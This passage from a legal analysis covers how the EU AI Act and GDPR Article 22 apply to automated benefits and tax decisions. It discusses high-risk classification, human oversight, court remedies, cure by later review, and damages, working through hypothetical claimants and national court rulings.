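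Recital 59 deals only with the law enforcement category, so it does not exempt tax authorities generally. The Dutch Benefits Service was part of the tax administration during the childcare benefits scandal, but a model that checks childcare benefits would fall under point 5(a) whichever body ran it. German child benefit is harder to classify because German law treats it as a tax refund. The draft lists family benefits as essential, so a court would probably look at what the payment is for.

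If a tax authority's criminal investigators use AI to profile suspects, the system is high-risk under point 6 of Annex III. If an authority has both criminal and administrative powers, the European Commission looks at what the authority intends to use the system for.

The high-risk duties also apply only to AI systems, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state. Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that calculates unemployment benefit from if-then rules is therefore probably not an AI system, even if it refuses thousands of claims with no official involved. Australia's Robodebt scheme would probably have fallen outside the Act for the same reason.

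But a system may still count as AI even if people wrote its rules. Recital 12 also includes techniques that draw inferences from knowledge people have encoded. A new annex added by the Digital Omnibus lists expert and knowledge-based systems among the types of AI, though it only defines which systems a certification body may assess and does not turn every set of rules into AI. A program that combines hundreds of expert rules to infer whether two people live as a couple is more likely to count than one that compares an income with a threshold. The case for calling it AI is stronger still if developers derived the rules or their weights from past cases.

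| Software | Probable position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A model that scores benefit claims for fraud before an official decides | High-risk |
| A chatbot that advises an official on the law in one claimant's case | High-risk |
| A tool that translates benefit applications | Listed, but exempt as a procedural or preparatory task |
| A program that calculates a benefit from fixed if-then rules | Not an AI system |
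| A model that selects VAT returns for an administrative check | AI, but not high-risk |
| A model that profiles suspects in a criminal tax investigation | High-risk |

Kastanas and Pavlidis criticise this scheme as unbalanced because the Act can exempt a listed system from the high-risk duties but does not automatically extend those duties to an unlisted system that seriously affects people's rights. Someone harmed by such an unlisted system has to rely on the GDPR and administrative law.

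### What applies before December 2027

Articles 14, 26 and 27 will apply to new benefits systems from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready.

If a system is already in use by then, Article 111(2) applies the Act to its provider and deployer only if its design later changes significantly. A new model with different indicators would probably count as a significant change, but routine retraining may not. Even without such a change, public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030.

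This grace period depends on when a type of system first came into use, not when a particular copy did. If one city starts using a fraud model in 2027, another city could buy the same model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the European Union did not postpone it, and it has applied since 2 August 2026. A claimant can argue that she already has a right to an explanation because the article refers directly to the systems in Annex III. The authority can reply that a system becomes high-risk only through Article 6, which does not yet apply to the listed purposes. It can also reply that Article 111(2) excludes existing systems from the whole Act except the prohibitions, and this second argument is hard to overcome. She can mention Article 86 in her request, but she should rely mainly on the GDPR and the duty to give reasons.

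Courts have been able to apply most of the prohibitions in Article 5 since February 2025. One bans social scoring, the rating of people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated context, or that is unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour. An authority that withheld housing benefit because of a score built from someone's social media activity could breach it. The ban is much harder to use against a model that checks claims for a means-tested benefit using income and household data.

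The duty in Article 4 to improve staff's understanding of AI also already applies. The Digital Omnibus on AI weakened it, so an authority must take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. An authority that gave its officials no training or guidance could still be in breach.

A judge can also use Article 14 as a description of good oversight before it becomes binding. In a case under Article 22 of the GDPR, it may be relevant that EU legislators think an overseer must be able to interpret and override the output. The authority can object that the legislators postponed this duty. That is a good defence to a claim that the authority breached Article 14, but it does not show that an official who could not interpret or override a score made a real decision.

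### Arguing a breach in a benefits appeal

Laux and Ruschemeier expect the duty to make people aware of automation bias to be difficult to enforce because the bias is hard to prove. A claimant has a better chance by focusing on the official's screen, training and powers, which all leave evidence.

Suppose a benefits office starts using a new fraud model in February 2028. In April the model flags the woman in the shared house, and an official suspends her payments. The office's records show the following:

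- The official saw a red label but no reason for it.
- The supplier's instructions warn that the model often mistakes lodgers for couples, and tell officials to check for separate leases.
- The office never passed these instructions on to its officials.
- Officials could confirm a flag alone, but needed a manager's approval to clear one.

The screen suggests a breach of Article 14, because the official could hardly interpret a bare label correctly. But that duty binds the supplier, and the woman is challenging a decision by the office. Her argument under Article 26 is stronger, because the office ignored the instructions, did not train the official to recognise a known error, and gave him no authority to clear the flag himself. She can show all of this without proving what he was thinking.

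The office may correctly answer that the AI Act is largely product safety law, which regulators enforce, and that it does not say a breach invalidates a benefit decision. The woman therefore has to connect the breach to a rule about decisions. She can argue that an official without the instructions or the authority to disagree did not meaningfully intervene, which brings the suspension under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a law allowed the office to decide automatically, the same facts suggest that its safeguards did not work in practice. She can also rely on the national duty to prepare decisions carefully, since the office had a written warning about lodgers and did not check whether she was one.

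An equality body or data protection authority may be able to help someone who cannot get the supplier's instructions. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the regulator that supervises AI systems for documents they need for their work. Where necessary, the regulator must obtain those documents from the supplier or the authority using the system.

The breach will matter much less if it did not affect the decision. If the official had telephoned the woman, read her lease and written down why he still thought she shared a household, the missing instructions would hardly matter. Compliance is also weak evidence that he reviewed the case properly. The office could have given him a clear screen, good training and full authority to remove the flag, and the log might still show that he confirmed it after eight seconds without opening the lease.

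## What a court orders when human oversight was missing

The GDPR bans certain automated decisions but does not specify what happens to a decision that breaches the ban. National law determines the remedy, which must be no worse than for a comparable breach of national law and must not make the right practically impossible to enforce. Claimants in different countries who prove the same rubber-stamping can therefore get different remedies.

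| Outcome | When a court is likely to choose it |
|---|---|
| Annulment | The authority cannot justify the decision, or no law allowed software to take it |
| Annulment and a new decision by the authority | The authority has discretion, or still has to gather facts |
| The court's own decision | The law allows only one right answer and the court has the facts |
| Cancelling or reducing a penalty | The money is owed, but the authority cannot prove fault |
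| Excluding evidence | The way the authority obtained it seriously violated a fundamental right |
| Damages | The breach caused harm that paying arrears does not repair |
| No consequence | A proper review could not have changed the result |

Authorities usually argue for the last outcome. German, Italian and Dutch law all let a court uphold a decision despite some procedural faults if the fault made no difference to the result. That is reasonable when software has correctly calculated a pension, but much less convincing when the question is whether two people share a household. No official made that judgment, so the court would have to guess what an official would have decided.

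The effect of an annulment also depends on what the software did. Payments normally resume if a court annuls the suspension of a benefit, but an applicant whose refusal is annulled still receives no benefit until someone decides her application again. She should therefore ask the court to decide it itself or at least to set a deadline.

### A tax demand that nobody can explain

In 2026 the *Italian Journal of Public Law* published national experts' answers to several invented cases. Zußner and Wang (2026) discuss one of them, alongside experts on other legal systems, in *An Erroneous Determination by an AI-Driven Fiscal Program*. In this case, Mrs Lupin receives a demand for extra tax for 2022, produced by a data-mining program, and a penalty for alleged fraud. Her income and tax were the same as in 2021, and the tax authority cannot give any reason for the demand other than the program's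 output.

The taxpayer has a good case in all seven EU countries covered, but the lack of an official's involvement is not the main reason in any of them. The Dutch, Italian and Spanish experts rely on the duty to give reasons. In Germany and France, the authority would lose because it could not show that she owed more. The Austrian expert says the demand should be corrected if her account of her income is right, and the Estonian expert stresses that the authority must ensure accuracy whatever tool it uses. Only the answer about the EU's own institutions starts from the lack of human intervention. A taxpayer should therefore complain about missing reasons and missing evidence as well as a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, since the first two are usually easier to prove.

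The countries differ more on who works out the right amount. A German finance court would require the tax office to break down its calculation, but the court would then investigate the facts and set the tax itself, because the office has no discretion over the amount. French tax courts can also cancel or reduce the tax. Austria's Federal Finance Court would have to establish the facts and replace the demand with its own decision, and could not adopt the program's result without checking it.

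The Dutch experts expect the court to annul the decision and order the tax administration to decide again on Mrs Lupin's objection. The court could instead use an "administrative loop", which lets the administration repair its reasoning while the appeal is pending. (Dutch courts can also substitute their own decision, and must do so for a fine they annul.)

When the court decides for itself, Mrs Lupin gets a final answer sooner but may never learn what went wrong. The German experts think a separate claim for an explanation would be inadmissible, and the Austrian expert sees no way to force the authority to explain its algorithm. In the Dutch loop, by contrast, an official can write reasons during the appeal. Those reasons cannot prove that anyone considered whether the tax was due before the demand went out, even if they prove that it is due.

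The penalty has to be considered separately from the tax. In France the authority always has to prove that a penalty is justified, even where the taxpayer has to prove that the tax itself is wrong. In Germany the fraud allegation can go to a criminal court, where the authority needs proof beyond reasonable doubt and the program's flag has no value as evidence. Suppose bank records show that Mrs Lupin did owe €4,000, and the authority added a €2,000 penalty for intent. If the only evidence of intent is a score, she should have to pay the €4,000 but not the penalty.

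### A fraud alert and a claimant who cannot prove his case

The second case is harder for the claimant. Zußner (2026) discusses it with the same group of experts in *A Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm*. A program flags Mr Capone, who has received unemployment benefit, and the authority asks him to prove he was out of work at the time. He cannot, so the authority demands the money back and adds a penalty. Most of the people the program flags are foreign nationals. An association of unemployed people wants to join his case, argue discrimination and see the program's code.

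According to the German experts, the court would uphold the repayment. Mr Capone has to prove that he qualified, and he cannot keep money he was not entitled to just because the office never screened nationals who cheated. German administrative law also has no general rule against using evidence from an unlawful search. Only the fraud charge would fail, because the prosecution has to prove that he was working.

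That answer may be too harsh on Mr Capone about the burden of proof. He is defending a benefit he has already received, not applying for one, and German social courts normally expect the authority to prove that an award was wrong. They may shift the burden if the missing facts concern the claimant's own affairs, such as undeclared work. A claimant in his position should not concede that he bears the burden of proof.

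The Dutch experts think he has a better chance. If he or the association shows facts that suggest discrimination, the authority has to prove that its data and algorithm do not discriminate unlawfully. It would also have to hand over the data needed to test that claim, probably including the program's parameters. In an exceptional case, the court could bar the authority from using what the check revealed, under the Supreme Court's 2021 rule on tax audits.

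EU law may require courts to exclude evidence in some tax cases, even in countries that have no such rule. In *WebMindLicenses* (C-419/14, 2015), a Hungarian VAT dispute, the Court of Justice held that a court must disregard evidence obtained in breach of Charter rights, and annul the decision if nothing else supports it. The case concerned intercepted communications and seized emails, so it does not establish that an unreviewed risk score is an equally serious breach.

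In Italy, the authority could argue that Mr Capone's chance to reply to the alert satisfies non-exclusivity. The Italian expert thinks this argument would help the authority. However, asking someone to prove his innocence gives an official something to check, but does not show that the official checked the flag.

The association matters because bias is rarely visible in a single case file. In the Netherlands it could probably join the appeal if it has legal personality, its statutes cover the interest at stake and it does more than litigate. But using the program is not a "decision" under Dutch administrative law, so the association would have to challenge the system itself in the civil courts, as the SyRI claimants did. In Germany it could not join the appeal and would have to complain to the anti-discrimination office or the labour ministry.

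De Bellis counts Austria among the countries where associations have broad standing, but the Austrian answer describes narrower rights. An association may request information from the authority, such as how many foreign nationals the program flagged, and sue if the authority refuses. In Mr Capone's appeal, however, it can only use the rights he has. De Bellis lists France among the countries where associations lack standing, but the French answer is about who may see the algorithm, and French associations are currently challenging the family benefits fund's scoring in their own name.

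| Country | Main ground against Mrs Lupin's demand | Who sets the amount | Burden of proof | Can the association join Mr Capone's case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | The demand is wrong | The court | The court establishes the facts | Not in its own right |
| Estonia | The authority must ensure accuracy | The authority reviews its decision | Discrimination must be proven | No, but it can support him |
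| France | The authority cannot justify the correction | The court | On the authority for corrections and penalties | Unclear, and only he may ask for the rules |
| Germany | Too little evidence | The court | On him for entitlement, on the authority for fraud | No |
| Italy | No reasons | Not addressed | On the association for discrimination, with a court expert if needed | Yes, if its statutes cover the issue |
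| Netherlands | No reasons | Usually the authority, in a new decision | Shifts to the authority once discrimination seems likely | Probably |
| Spain | No reasons | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes |

France is unusually strict in enforcing its duty to disclose the use of an algorithm. Ferrari Zumbini reports in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that a decision without the required statement is void. A claimant who finds the statement missing may not have to prove anything about the official.

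### Whether a later human review cures the decision

Suppose software makes a decision without legal authority, the claimant objects, and an official properly examines the whole case and reaches the same result. The court then has to decide whether the original defect still matters.

In *Keine Befreiung von der Rundfunkbeitragspflicht aus Gewissensgründen* (2021), Bavaria's higher administrative court (VGH München) ruled that a lack of human involvement at first did not invalidate two notices for the fee that German households pay for public broadcasting. A man had argued that the notices, from 2016, were invalid because software had issued them without legal authority. The court did not decide whether the software had that authority, because an employee had reviewed the notices after he objected and had signed a decision in June 2017.

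Under German procedural law, the original notice and the objection decision form a unit, and the court reviews the notice as changed by the objection decision. The reviewer can change, cancel or replace the original notice, including its reasons. The court therefore held that the notices were not fully automated, and that the review had in any case "healed" the defect, even if the notices had originally been void.

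This is weak authority on Article 22, because the GDPR did not yet apply to those notices. In *Automatisierter Erlass von Rundfunkbeitragsbescheiden* (2021), VG München used the same reasoning for a notice of July 2020, when the GDPR applied, but it did not discuss Article 22.

The facts of that second case count somewhat against the theory. The notice covered 27 months of fees. The man objected that someone else was already paying for the flat, but did not name her, and an employee rejected his objection within about a month. After he sued and named his sister, the broadcaster withdrew the fees for 16 of the 27 months. The court still called the employee's review comprehensive, although asking the man at the objection stage who was paying might have spared him most of the case.

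There is still a serious case for cure. The claimant has already had a fresh reassessment, and annulling the decision would often just send the same facts back to the same office and make her wait longer for an answer. Dutch law requires a full reconsideration at the objection stage, and the Dutch Council of State, in advice published in Officiële bekendmakingen, urged the government to promote "human" reconsideration of automated decisions at that stage. But recommending this safeguard does not imply that it makes an unlawful decision lawful.

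By contrast, *Gegevensbescherming de bestuursrechtelijke aspecten van de AVG* (2023) reports that Dutch researchers found the chance to object does not by itself satisfy Article 22. An objection also cannot replace the authorising law that the article requires. If later review always cured the breach, an authority could automate decisions without permission and without risk, because it would need an official to review only the cases of people who complained.

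During the pandemic, North Rhine-Westphalia paid emergency aid to more than 430,000 businesses and self-employed people, and later used an automated procedure to determine how much each could keep. On 17 March 2023 the state's higher administrative court set aside the final notices in the cases before it, but the state could still issue new notices and reclaim overpayments. According to a motion by the opposition AfD-Fraktion im Landtag NRW, *Rückforderungen von „Corona-Soforthilfen“ für Empfänger fair und nachvollziehbar gestalten* (2023), the court's reasons included that software had issued the notices without a legal basis and that the procedure ignored the binding terms of the original grants.

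Roughly 320,000 recipients had received a final notice by then. Fewer than one in a hundred sued: a government paper published by the Landtag NRW, the state parliament, puts the number at 1,600, while the motion gives about 2,500. Three days before the ruling, the state cabinet had decided to keep the unchallenged notices in force, according to another Landtag NRW paper, and about 315,000 of them stand. Many recipients probably had no grounds for complaint, but the others cannot benefit from a judgment they did not seek. VG Koblenz (2024) took a strict approach, dismissing a claim against four notices without examining them because the claimant had not first lodged an objection, for which the limit was one month.

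The reviewer may also start from the system's result. The authority may already have deducted the money from the next month's benefit before anyone reviews the decision.

The Court of Justice's reasoning in *Kamino* (C-129/13, 2014), a case about the right to be heard, also fits cases of missing human oversight well, because both safeguards are meant to catch mistakes before they do harm. Dutch customs had demanded duties without first hearing the companies concerned. The Court held that hearing them at the objection stage did not make up for this if they could not get the demand suspended in the meantime. It added that a national court need annul the demand only if the outcome could have been different without the breach.

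The most sensible solution is probably to treat a real review as a new decision that takes effect on its own date. If a benefit is suspended on 3 March and an official properly upholds the suspension on 24 March, the suspension is lawful only from 24 March. The authority should pay the benefit for the three weeks in between, and could reclaim it only if an official found that the claimant was not entitled to it. The Munich courts did not distinguish between the periods before and after the review, and a German authority will argue that the unity of the procedure rules out doing so. A court that accepts that a later review can cure the original decision should at least test that review as strictly as it would test an official's part in the first decision.

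The question now matters much less for broadcasting fees, because a specific provision has allowed automated notices since June 2020 and VG Regensburg (2026) found it a sufficient legal basis.

### Damages under Article 82 of the GDPR

Annulling a decision does not compensate a person for losses it caused, such as overdraft charges. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage because of a breach of the regulation can claim compensation from the controller. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), the Court of Justice set three conditions: a breach, actual damage, and a causal link between them. A claimant who proves that no official reviewed the case must therefore also prove that this caused damage, though the damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

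Article 82 covers distress and other non-material harm as well as financial loss, so it can offer claimants more than national law does. In a third hypothetical case, about policing, the experts De Bellis compares said that German and Austrian law would compensate only financial loss. That limit cannot apply to a claim under Article 82. In the case about the Bulgarian tax agency, the Court held that fear about what might happen to one's data can also count, but the national court must check that the fear is well founded.

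Fault is also easier to establish under Article 82. Italy's Council of State expects claimants to show negligence, such as a significant programming error or a serious failure to check how the system was working. Under Article 82, the controller is presumed to be at fault unless it proves that it was in no way responsible, as the Court of Justice held in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (C-667/21, 2023). An authority can hardly prove this by blaming its software, because legal systems treat an algorithm's mistake as the administration's own, as Ferrari Zumbini notes. In *juris* (C-741/21, 2024), the Court held that a controller does not escape liability just because someone acting under its authority, such as an official, ignored instructions.

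Compensation under Article 82 may be small. It makes up for the harm and does not punish, so a court cannot increase it because the authority behaved badly or did the same to thousands of others.

Causation is usually the hardest condition to meet. The woman in the shared house whose payments stopped for three weeks missed her rent, paid a €40 late fee and €25 in bank charges, and spent the time afraid of eviction. Her tenancy agreement was already in the file, so an official who had looked on 3 March would probably have left the payments alone. She can claim the €65 and ask for compensation for the distress, even though the office has since paid the arrears. If the agreement had shown that she did share a household, an official who reviewed the case properly would also have stopped the payments, and she could not recover the charges as damage caused by the lack of human review.
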